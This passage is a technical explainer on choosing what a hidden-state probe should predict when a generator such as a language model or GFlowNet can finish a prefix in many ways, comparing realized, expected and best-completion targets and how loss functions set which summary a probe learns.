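# Choosing what a probe should predict when a generator can complete one prefix in many ways

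## Probes, prefixes and sampled completions

A probe is a small predictor, usually a linear one, that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger neural network while keeping the network fixed. They run the network on many inputs, store the activations, and fit the probe to predict some property of those inputs, such as the part of speech of a word or the sentiment of a review. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method back to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. While those early probes predicted properties of existing text, more recent work also uses probes to forecast properties of text that a language model has not yet written, such as whether a program will run correctly or how long an answer will be. This adds a difficulty, because the model may write something different each time it runs.

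### Building an output one step at a time

A generator is a model that produces an object in steps. A language model generates text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically ten thousand to a hundred thousand words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token. A separate rule then picks one token, which is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again. This repeats until the rule picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

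Molecules can grow the same way. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes generative flow networks, a family of generators that start from an empty graph and attach one building block per step, never removing any. The molecule gets a reward, for example its binding strength to a target protein, only after the generator picks an "exit" action that declares it complete. In the setup of *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026), a molecule has at most 8 blocks from a list of 105 fragments. Choosing from that list eight times gives about 10<sup>16</sup> possible sequences, before counting the different places where a block can attach.

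A prefix is the unfinished output, together with its prompt, at the point where the experimenter applies the probe. A completion is one way of continuing the prefix to a finished output. "The capital of France is" is a prefix; "Paris." is one completion and "a city on the Seine." is another. Three joined fragments are also a prefix, and a completion is any series of further attachments that ends in the exit action. (With molecules there is a wrinkle: several orders of attachment can lead to the same partial structure, so the prefix is the structure itself and not the route to it.)

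The property of interest usually belongs to the finished object. For example, a program passes or fails its tests only once it is complete, and the binding strength of a partly generated molecule is not worth measuring.

### From probabilities to a finished output

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations, called a hidden state, at every token position. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 29 hidden states per position, one per layer, each 2,048 numbers long.

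The last hidden state $h$ determines the probabilities of the next token. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains, every token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $u_v$, and the inner product $z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle$ is that token's raw score, or logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

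Multiplying these probabilities across the steps of a completion gives the probability of the whole completion. The model therefore assigns a probability to every possible completion of a prefix, although there are too many to list.

It does not settle which ending appears. That depends on the decoding setting, the rule that turns next-token probabilities into output.

Sampling at a temperature $T$ divides every logit by $T$ and draws the next token at random from the resulting probabilities. At $T = 1$, these are the model's original probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. Many deployed systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing.

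Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with no randomness. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "Paris" has probability 0.92 after "The capital of France is", so greedy decoding writes "Paris" every time.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results. It can find a probable sequence even when the first token is not the most probable one. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, but the best follow-up to A has probability 0.5 and the best follow-up to B has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, while a beam of width two finds the sequence through B, with probability 0.36. Beam search still examines only a few candidates at a time, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, point out that it does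 not guarantee the most probable output.

A policy is a model together with its decoding setting. The same network gives two policies at temperatures 0.6 and 1.2, because the same completion has a different probability under each. Greedy decoding also gives a policy. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats it as a distribution that puts all its mass on a single token. A prefix has one completion under greedy decoding or beam search (ties aside), but very many under sampling.

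A rollout is one completion sampled from the policy, starting at a given prefix. Two rollouts from the same prefix can differ from the first token, and a rollout rarely has the most probable token at every step. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, about one rollout in 2,900 has it at all ten. The greedy output, which always takes the most probable token, is therefore a poor guide to the details of a sampled output.

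### Training a probe on hidden states

Suppose an experimenter wants to know, before a language model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The recipe is to run the model on many programming tasks and save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model then writes its first attempt, the task's unit tests run on it, and the result becomes the label: 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure. The probe is the formula

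$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the saved hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights (one per number in $h$) and $b$ is a constant. For a yes-or-no property, $g$ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For a numerical property such as length, $g$ does nothing. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the prediction error on the labelled examples small, and leaves the language model alone.

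Even a linear probe can fit a few hundred labels by accident when its input is a vector of 2,048 numbers, so it needs to be scored on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it. In the code experiment, the probe reached a mean AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.881 on held-out tasks over 50 random splits. A predictor given only the length of the prompt reached 0.657, so prompt length accounts for some of the signal but not most of the probe's margin above chance.

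Neighbouring hidden states in a chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so states held out from a chain are not a fair test of a probe trained on the others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore divides the questions, rather than the states, into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four. Preprocessing steps should also be learned without the held-out data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers before fitting the probe, and computes the compression from the training portion only.

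According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a good held-out score shows that the hidden state contains information about the property in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model uses that information. Belinkov attributes this limit to the procedure, in which the experimenter fits the probe after the model has learned its own task, and the probe's score does not depend on what the later layers do with the hidden state. To find out whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

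Information can even be present in a model that hasn't learned it. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a molecule generator for chemical properties and got high scores. The same probes did essentially as well on a randomly initialised network of identical design; for drug-likeness, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. The information came from how the network encodes atoms and bonds, and training had added almost nothing that the probes could detect.

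### The scores

Six scores cover most of the literature. In the examples below, a "pass" is a program that passes its tests.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases with the correct predicted label | 8 correct calls on 10 programs: 0.8 |
| AUROC | Probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half | Two passes score 0.9 and 0.4, one failure scores 0.6; one of the two pairs is in the right order: 0.5 |
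| Squared error | Square of the gap between prediction and outcome, averaged over cases | Prediction 0.7, outcome 1: 0.09 |
| Absolute error | Size of the gap, averaged over cases | Prediction 120 tokens, actual length 150: 30 |
| Log loss | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, averaged over cases | A pass predicted at 0.7 costs 0.36 if it happens and 1.20 if the program fails |
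| Rank correlation | Agreement between two orderings, from −1 to 1 | Three molecules, two pairs in the right order and one reversed: (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33 (Kendall's version) |

AUROC and rank correlation depend only on how the predictions are ordered. As *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) explains, rescaling the predictions without reordering them leaves AUROC unchanged but can change squared error a lot. A probe that gives every passing program 0.02 and every failing one 0.01 has a perfect AUROC, but its outputs are useless as probabilities.

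AUROC also depends on which cases are paired. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software tasks that one AI agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a failure predictor gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The 20 runs include 10 failures and 10 successes, which form 100 failure-success pairs. The predictor orders 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and it ties on the other 18, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, every attempt has the same score, so all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.50. Within-prompt AUROC uses only pairs of runs that share a prompt or task, so it measures how well a predictor separates good runs from bad ones without giving it credit for identifying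 hard tasks.

### One prefix, many endings

Each input to an ordinary classifier has one label. For example, if a word is a noun in a given sentence, it is a noun every time someone checks. The easier of the two software tasks has no single label at the start of a run, because the agent will probably solve it but failed one time in ten.

The same thing happens with numerical properties. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the total length of a response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median length. The researchers also drew ten completions for each test prompt and found that a completion's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. This variation,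 which nothing in the prompt can resolve, is large enough to account for most of the probe's error. When the prompt instead told the model to count down from a stated number, which fixed the length in advance, the error dropped to 5.3 tokens.

Merzouk and colleagues conclude that their probe estimates a central tendency of the length distribution rather than the length of the particular response. Which central tendency a probe estimates depends on the score. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, squared error and log loss correspond to the mean, absolute error to the median, and accuracy to the most frequent label. An experimenter who picks a training loss by habit therefore also chooses which summary of the distribution the probe estimates, perhaps without noticing.

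Ten rollouts from the same half-built molecule might give a final drug-likeness of 0.2 seven times, 0.5 twice and 0.9 once. The median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.33, but a chemist who plans to make only the best of the ten cares about the 0.9. If the experimenter ran the generator only once, the label would be whichever value came up, most likely 0.2. The prefix and its hidden state are the same in every case, so "the final property of this molecule" doesn't specify a single target. The experimenter has to decide whether the probe should predict the outcome that occurred, the average outcome or the best attainable one.

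## Three possible targets and the question each answers

Let $s$ be the prefix, $\pi$ the policy, and $f$ a function that assigns a number to any finished output $x$, such as a molecule's drug-likeness. For a yes-or-no property, $f(x)$ is 1 or 0. The policy completes $s$ into $x$ with probability $\pi(x \mid s)$.

The realized outcome is the property of the one completion that the policy in fact produced:

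$$Y = f(x), \quad x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

The expected outcome weights every completion by its probability:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid s, \pi] = \sum_x \pi(x \mid s)\, f(x)$$

The best-completion value ignores the probabilities and takes the highest value in a set $A(s)$ of allowed completions:

$$M(s) = \max_{x \in A(s)} f(x)$$

Running the generator again from the same prefix can change $Y$ but not $V(s)$. Changing the temperature usually changes $V(s)$. It does not change $M(s)$ as long as the allowed set of completions stays the same, because a completion with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as a likely one. For the same reason, a best-completion value means little unless the allowed set is stated. If there is no limit on length, almost every prefix has a perfect completion, because a language model could in principle abandon a faulty half-written proof and start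 again.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, call $V$ the value function. When the only reward comes at the end, it obeys a simple recursion, which He, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks*, use to compute it. For a finished output, $V$ is just $f$. For a prefix, it is the average over the next steps $a$, where $sa$ is the prefix with $a$ added:

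$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(sa)$$

If the allowed set contains every reachable completion, the best-completion value follows the same recursion as $V$, with a maximum in place of the average: $M(s) = \max_a M(sa)$. Unlike $V$, which can rise or fall with each new token, $M$ can only stay the same or fall, because adding a token rules out some completions and never creates new ones.

### A toy generator

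Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), an introduction to decoding, has an example small enough to work through by hand. If we replace its words with letters, the next token after the prefix is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 and C with 0.1. Three tokens can follow A, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and two can follow B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the only ending with the property of interest is B followed by its more likely continuation.

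| Completion | Probability | Property |
|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0 |
| A, second continuation | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0 |
| A, third continuation | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0 |
| B, first continuation | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 |
| B, second continuation | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |
| C, any continuation | 0.10 | 0 |

The expected outcome is 0.36. In 36% of sampled runs the realized outcome is 1, and in the rest it is 0. Greedy decoding takes A and then its first continuation, so its outcome is 0. Beam search of width two finds the most probable ending, B's first continuation, so its outcome is 1. The best-completion value over all endings is also 1.

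Beam search gets the right answer here by luck, because it searches for probable outputs and has no access to the property. If A's first continuation had the property instead, greedy decoding would score 1 and beam search 0, the expected outcome would be 0.20, and the best-completion value would still be 1.

The answer to "does this prefix lead to the property?" is therefore no, yes or 36%, depending on what the question means. Two experimenters, one using greedy outputs to label prefixes and the other using beam-search outputs, would give this prefix opposite labels, although its hidden state is identical in both datasets.

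The first sampled token largely determines the outcome. If it is A or C, both $V$ and $M$ fall to 0 and no later token can help. If it is B, $V$ rises from 0.36 to 0.9, because there is still a one in ten chance of failure at the next step, while $M$ stays at 1.

When the policy has no randomness, the realized and expected outcomes are the same. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses this setting to test whether language models plan ahead. Its probes predict the token the model will write $k$ positions later and are trained on greedy completions of passages from the Pile, a large text collection. A good score shows that the hidden state carries information about what greedy decoding will write, but it doesn't show whether the same probe would predict sampled text.

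### Forecasting or stopping this run

Someone deciding whether to stop a run wants to know how that run will end, so the natural target is its realized outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used this target for their hidden-state probes. They cut recorded runs of a software agent after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns, replayed each unfinished run through the model, and took the last token's hidden state at four depths of the 40-layer network. They labeled every prefix with the eventual result of the run it came from. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* has the same kind of target but is applied earlier, when the prefix is only the prompt.

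A positive result means that the hidden state helps separate runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, but the ending may still be undetermined. Suppose half of all prefixes have a 36% chance of success, like the toy prefix, and half have a 90% chance. A probe that outputs only each prefix's chance of success has an AUROC of 0.79, even though every run could still succeed or fail.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The hidden state may lack the information, it may hold the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, or the outcome may depend on random draws that haven't happened yet. With one run per prefix, the experimenter can't distinguish these explanations. At the toy prefix, for example, always predicting "no" is the best possible yes-or-no forecast and is right in 64% of runs, so no probe could be expected to do better.

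Deciding whether to stop also requires comparing the current run with a fresh attempt. If starting over takes about as much compute as finishing, a run that has drawn A should stop, because continuing succeeds with probability 0 and starting over succeeds with probability 0.36. A run that has drawn B should continue, because it succeeds with probability 0.9. This decision requires a probability of success, not just a forecast of success or failure. Training a probe on realized outcomes can produce that probability, because single outcomes push its prediction toward their average.

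### Estimating a success rate or allocating compute

When a decision covers many runs, the probe should predict the expected outcome. A company choosing which of several models should receive a question wants to know how often each would answer it correctly, so chance variation in a single attempt is just noise. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the probability that an answer sampled from the model is correct. The paper estimates this as the share of correct answers among 50 rollouts per question, or 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that took more compute to run. A linear probe then predicts this share from the hidden state near the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

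On about 3,000 held-out competition mathematics questions, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the measured success rate was 0.64 for two Qwen mathematics models. A predictor based on the words in the question reached 0.47, so the hidden states contained more information about success than the wording did. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high.

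A positive result of this kind means that the hidden state carries information about how well the policy tends to do from this point. That is enough to rank questions by difficulty or decide where extra attempts would help, but not to predict which attempts will succeed. For example, a probe that outputs 0.36 at the toy prefix gives the exact success rate but no further information about any single run.

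A probe's failure is more informative when its labels are averaged over rollouts than when they are realized outcomes. With enough rollouts, averaging removes the randomness of individual runs from the labels, so a failure suggests a problem with the hidden state or the form of the probe. With only a few rollouts, the labels are still noisy, and that noise could also explain the failure.

The target should describe the procedure that will actually run. Lugoloobi and colleagues also built a router, which sends each question to the model with the highest value of

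$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probe's estimate that model $i$ will succeed, $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. The models in this test did not answer with a single sample. Each drew five answers and submitted the most common one, so the researchers trained the routing probes to predict whether that vote would be correct.

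The chance that a majority vote succeeds can be very different from the average success rate. For example, the toy generator's endings could be answers to a question, with B's first continuation as the correct one. If the wrong endings all give different answers, the correct answer is the most common, with probability 0.36 against 0.20 for the next, and a large enough vote will almost always select it. If the wrong endings all give the same answer, that answer has probability 0.64 and the vote will almost always fail. The expected outcome is 0.36 in both cases, so the chance of winning the vote can't be calculated from it alone.

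Lugoloobi and colleagues treat success under greedy decoding, success by majority vote and the average success rate as distinct targets. They also conclude that the first two are easier to predict than the third, but their evidence is weak. They compare AUROCs, mostly above 0.7, for the first two with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 for the third. These metrics use different scales, and the numbers come from different sets of questions.

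### Asking whether a prefix can still be rescued

When a run is failing, the best-completion value is the relevant target because it measures whether the prefix still has a good completion. If it does, it may be worth resuming from there with more samples or a better search; otherwise, the only remedy is to go back to an earlier point.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how badly a probe with another target can serve this purpose. They collected wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and sampled rollouts from many points along each one. From these they sorted the failures into three kinds:

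- In a *capability gap*, the rollouts almost never succeed, even from the bare problem.
- In a *near miss*, the solution ends wrongly, but up to the last point tested another continuation could still have reached the right answer.
- In the remaining failures, the solution was recoverable at first and one step made it unrecoverable.

Capability gaps were the most common kind for both models.

The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was correct. It did this reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models (a classifier using eleven features of the text reached 0.78 and 0.77). But among the larger model's wrong solutions, it gave at least a 0.5 probability of being correct to 81% of those that one step had ruined and to 47% of the near misses. In a random pair of one ruined solution and one near miss, it scored the ruined one higher with probability 0.76. Using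 this score to choose which failed solutions to resume would therefore favour the ruined ones.

A second probe, which used rollout success rates as labels for the wrong solutions, reversed the order, with the same probability at 0.40. This fits the idea that the target matters but doesn't prove it, because the two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule.

Subhnil and colleagues count a solution as recoverable at a given point if its success rate, there or at some later tested point, is above 0.1. They call the highest of these rates the best reachable value, which is different from the best-completion value. In the toy generator, a run that draws B and then fails has successive success rates of 0.36, 0.9 and 0, so its best reachable value at the prefix is 0.9. A run that draws A has rates of 0.36, 0 and 0, so its best reachable value at the same prefix is 0.36. The best-completion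 value at that prefix is 1 for both runs. Because the best reachable value depends on where the run went next, a probe that sees only the prefix cannot always predict it.

A positive result on the best-completion value means that the hidden state separates prefixes with a good ending in the allowed set from prefixes without one. Sampling may still miss that ending. If the successful continuation in the toy generator had a probability of 0.001, the value would still be 1, but a thousand attempts would all miss it more than a third of the time. A negative result doesn't show that the prefixes have no good ending. Finding the best ending may take a search that the network never carries out, and the hidden state would then not show whether a good ending exists, even when one does.

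### Which quantity the network needs for its own task

A probe is more likely to find a quantity if the network needs it to produce its output. These quantities are hard to identify for most generators, but for generative flow networks they follow from the mathematics.

A flow network is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Jain and colleagues contrast two ways of training a network on the outcomes $y$ that can follow from an input $x$. If the network is trained to predict the reward $R(x, y)$ of sampled outcomes with squared error, it converges to the expected reward, $\sum_y p(y \mid x) R(x, y)$. If it is trained with a flow network's loss, it converges to the unweighted sum of rewards, $\sum_y R(x, y)$. The corresponding quantity for an unfinished object is its flow.

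Suppose each object can be built in only one way, so the possible constructions form a tree. The flow at a prefix is then the total reward of all objects reachable from it. Let prefix P lead to three objects with rewards 1, 1 and 8, and prefix Q to two objects with rewards of 5 each.

| | Prefix P | Prefix Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of reachable objects | 1, 1, 8 | 5, 5 |
| Flow | 10 | 10 |
| Expected reward under the network's policy | 6.6 | 5 |
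| Best reward | 8 | 5 |

A correctly trained network choosing between P and Q picks each one half the time because their flows are equal. From P it produces the three objects with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.6. From Q the reward is always 5.

The generator needs only the flows of P and Q to choose between them. If a hidden state encoded the flow perfectly and nothing else, a probe for expected reward or best reward could not distinguish P from Q. That failure would not show that the network had learned its task badly. Success could also be misleading, because prefixes with large flows often lead to large rewards, so a probe for expected reward can score well by picking up flow.

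An ordinary reinforcement learner would need a different target on the same tree. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the reward comes only at the end and actions have predictable effects, maximizing expected reward amounts to searching for the single most rewarding object. Such a learner should always choose P to reach the 8.

Flow has a precise link to expected outcomes if the objective also includes a bonus for randomness. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the logarithm of the flow equals the best value an agent can achieve under that objective. On a tree, this value is the average log reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how spread out they are. The two terms are 1.66 and 0.64 at P, and 1.61 and 0.69 at Q. Both pairs add up to 2.30, the natural logarithm of their shared flow, 10.

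He and colleagues found a second link, to an agent that picks every step uniformly at random. This agent would earn 10/3 on average from P and 5 from Q. Multiplying each average by the number of branches, three for P and two for Q, gives a flow of 10 in both cases. So on a tree, flow is a rescaled expected outcome under the random agent's policy, not the network's own.

The training loss affects what a probe is likely to find. As He and colleagues describe, a loss called detailed balance makes the network output an estimate of the flow at every prefix. Another loss, trajectory balance, fits only the total flow at the start and the probabilities of the steps. At P, a network trained with trajectory balance needs only the ratio 1 : 1 : 8 to choose the next step, not the total of 10. Failing to find flow would be surprising in a network trained with detailed balance, but much less so in one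 trained with trajectory balance.

Most molecules can be built in several orders, so the possible constructions form a graph in which different prefixes can lead to the same object. The flow at a prefix then depends on how each object's reward is split among the routes to it. Suppose the object with reward 8 can also be reached from a third prefix. If its reward is split equally between the two routes, the flow at P is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The network moves from P to the three objects with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, and the expected reward at P drops from 6.6 to about 5.7. The best reward reachable from P is still 8, and the network as a whole still produces every object in proportion to its reward.

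The designer can choose the split. Bengio and colleagues mention giving equal weight to every preceding state, favouring short routes, or letting the network learn whatever split makes training easiest. In one of their example graphs, a state has a flow of 4, while the rewards of the objects reachable from it add up to 6. According to *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025), the training task usually has many solutions, and fixing the split leaves exactly one. Two networks can therefore sample equally well and have different flows at the same half-built molecule, so labels for a flow probe have to come from the split that the probed network uses.

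This helps explain why the probes of A S and colleagues did about as well on an untrained molecule generator as on a trained one. The probes predicted properties of the current molecule that software can compute from its structure, such as size, polarity and drug-likeness, rather than what the network would do next. The researchers note that the network's skill is choosing a sequence of actions, and that none of their probes tests it. Flow or next-step probabilities would have been closer to what training changed.

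The argument is weaker for language models. A model trained on text learns to predict the next token, so whether a proof will turn out correct matters only as far as it helps that prediction. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that hidden states predicted how hard humans find a question (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model itself would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). Human difficulty may simply be easier to infer from the text, since the words of the question alone predicted it at 0.72 to 0.74 and the models' success at only 0.25 to 0.47. The gap in the hidden-state results therefore may not mean that the models represent human difficulty and largely ignore their own.

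### Other summaries

For a yes-or-no property, the expected outcome fully determines the distribution of a single run's outcome, so a success rate of 0.36 means a failure rate of 0.64. Numerical properties allow more choices of target. The median suits someone who wants a typical value that a few extreme completions cannot shift. The full distribution, or a high percentile of it, suits someone who must reserve enough memory for a long answer and faces serious consequences for guessing too low.

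Mixing these summaries can distort a comparison. Merzouk and colleagues trained their length probes with squared error, which teaches a probe to predict the mean, and compared them with a constant guess of the median. Output lengths often have a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the median. If the score is absolute error, this puts the probe at a small disadvantage, which makes its lead over the constant guess more convincing.

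Someone who can check several attempts and keep any that works needs yet another target, the chance of success within $k$ tries.

| Question | Target | Value at the toy prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Will this run succeed, or should it stop? | Realized outcome | 1 in 36% of runs, otherwise 0 |
| How often does sampling succeed from here, and where should compute go? | Expected outcome | 0.36 |
| Will the greedy or beam-search output succeed? | Outcome of that one output | 0 for greedy, 1 for a beam of width two |
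| Can this prefix still be rescued? | Best-completion value, with its allowed set | 1 over all endings |
| Will at least one of several attempts succeed? | Success within $k$ tries | 0.36 for one try, approaching 1 for many |
| What is a typical result, or a bad one? | Median, or the full distribution | Median 0; 64% failures, 36% successes |

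## Training on one sampled outcome per prefix

Training most probes of future outcomes requires only one run per prompt. The experimenter lets the generator run to the end, saves the hidden state at several points, and measures the property of the finished output. The experimenter then labels every saved state with that measurement and fits the probe to these pairs. If a 20-step solution to a mathematics problem ends in a wrong answer, all 20 hidden states get the label 0, including those from before the mistake.

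These labels are realized outcomes. With the usual losses, however, the best prediction a probe can make from them is an expected outcome.

### What the probe learns

Take all the prefixes that share one hidden state $h$. The probe has access only to $h$, so it gives them all the same prediction $c$. Its average squared error on them is

$$\mathbb{E}[(c - Y)^2 \mid h] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid h) + (c - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h])^2$$

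The first term does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero when $c = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h]$. Log loss has the same optimum for a yes-or-no property. If a share $q$ of the outcomes are 1, the average log loss is $-q \log c - (1-q)\log(1-c)$. Its derivative is $(c-q)/(c(1-c))$, which is zero at $c = q$.

The prefix fully determines the hidden state, so the average outcome given $h$ can be computed in two stages. Averaging over the completions of each prefix gives $V(s)$, and averaging $V(s)$ over the prefixes that share $h$ gives

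$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[V(s) \mid h]$$

This equals $V(s)$ itself only if $h$ keeps all the information in the prefix that affects the outcome. Suppose two equally common prefixes have the same hidden state but success rates of 0.36 and 0.9. The best prediction for both is the average rate, 0.63, which is too high for the first prefix and too low for the second.

Subhnil and colleagues prove this result for final labels copied to every step. They do not test whether their hidden states keep all the relevant information, and they point out that reading two layers at one token position may lose some of it. A probe can be well calibrated even if some of this information is lost. In the example, the probe cannot tell a weak prefix from a strong one, but it is perfectly calibrated because 63% of the runs with a prediction of 0.63 succeed.

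A linear probe usually can't reach the optimum at every $h$, because it has to fit all hidden states with one set of weights. But for any probe $g$, linear or not, the error against realized outcomes splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g(h) - Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g(h) - V(s))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s)]$$

The last term is the chance variation that remains once the prefix is fixed, and it is the same for every probe. So with unlimited data, the linear probe that best fits the sampled outcomes also best fits the expected outcomes.

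So a probe trained on realized outcomes already estimates the expected outcome. Replacing its labels with exact success rates would remove noise without changing what the probe converges to. At the toy prefix, a single label has a standard deviation of 0.48 around its mean of 0.36, so it takes about 100 labels from equivalent prefixes to bring the standard error of their average below 0.05. The choice of target also changes the test score. A probe that outputs 0.36 for this prefix has a mean squared error of 0 against the expected outcome and 0.23 against realized outcomes.

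Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They minimize squared error separately for each partial solution, so the best prediction is the share of sampled solutions beginning with it that end correctly. For the question alone, this is an average over all the samples. But a long partial solution usually occurs in only one sample, so its share is 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to match these shares on its training data would only have memorized the outcomes. In practice, the method depends on the model making similar predictions for similar prefixes, which averages out chance differences between samples.

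Yu and colleagues also tested the method, training a separate value model, rather than a probe on a frozen network, to guide generation. At each step, the generator proposed several continuations and the search kept those with the highest predicted value. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers arithmetically to make 24, the search solved 78.7% of puzzles while examining 20 candidates per step. Greedy decoding solved 11%, and a majority vote over 100 samples solved 11.7%. Labels from single runs were therefore good enough to rank partial solutions, although a ranking can be useful even when the predicted probabilities are inaccurate.

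### The loss chooses the summary

Whether a probe trained this way learns to predict the expected outcome depends on the loss. Suppose five runs from one prefix have lengths of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 600 tokens. The single prediction that minimizes squared error over these runs is their mean, 200 tokens, while the one that minimizes absolute error is their median, 100 tokens.

| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
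|---|---|---|
| 100 (median) | 50,000 | 100 |
| 200 (mean) | 40,000 | 160 |

Predicting the mean minimises average squared error, and predicting the median minimises average absolute error. To see why the median works, consider raising a prediction by one token. This adds one to the absolute error for every length at or below the prediction and subtracts one for every length above it. Raising the prediction from 100 to 101 increases the error on four runs and reduces it on one, so the average absolute error rises by 0.6. The average is lowest when as many lengths fall below the prediction as above it, which is the case at the median.

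When the score doesn't match the target, a good forecaster can score worse than an uninformed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters on a simulated volatile asset price. One knew the process that generated the prices and always predicted the true mean. Another guessed 5 every day, and the third guessed 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, against 22.73 for the guess of 5 and 7.61 for the guess of 0.05. But the guess of 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecast, 0.96 against 0.97. Most of the simulated prices were small and a few were very large, so the mean was well above the typical value.

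Output lengths can have the same shape. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from the same prompts with two language models. For six example prompts, the longest output was between 2 and 4 times the median length. They write that most existing length predictors use one sampled length as the label, which they call unreliable. Such labels are noisy, but they don't change the target, because the conditional median still minimizes expected absolute error on single sampled lengths.

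Averaging several runs into one label doesn't change the target with squared error, but it can with absolute error. In the example, a probe trained on single lengths with absolute error learns to predict 100. If each label were the average of many runs, the labels and the probe's prediction would all be close to 200.

Absolute error is also a poor choice for yes-or-no properties. Predicting the median outcome minimizes it, and the median is 0 whenever the chance of success is below one half. The ideal prediction at the toy prefix would therefore be 0, the same as for a prefix with a 1% chance of success.

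Other losses train the probe to predict other summaries of the outcomes. To predict the 90th percentile of length, an experimenter can penalize each token of underestimation nine times as heavily as each token of overestimation. In the example, the best prediction is then 600 tokens. Gneiting notes that some summaries have no corresponding loss, including conditional value-at-risk, a finance measure of the average of the worst outcomes.

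### Many rows, few labels

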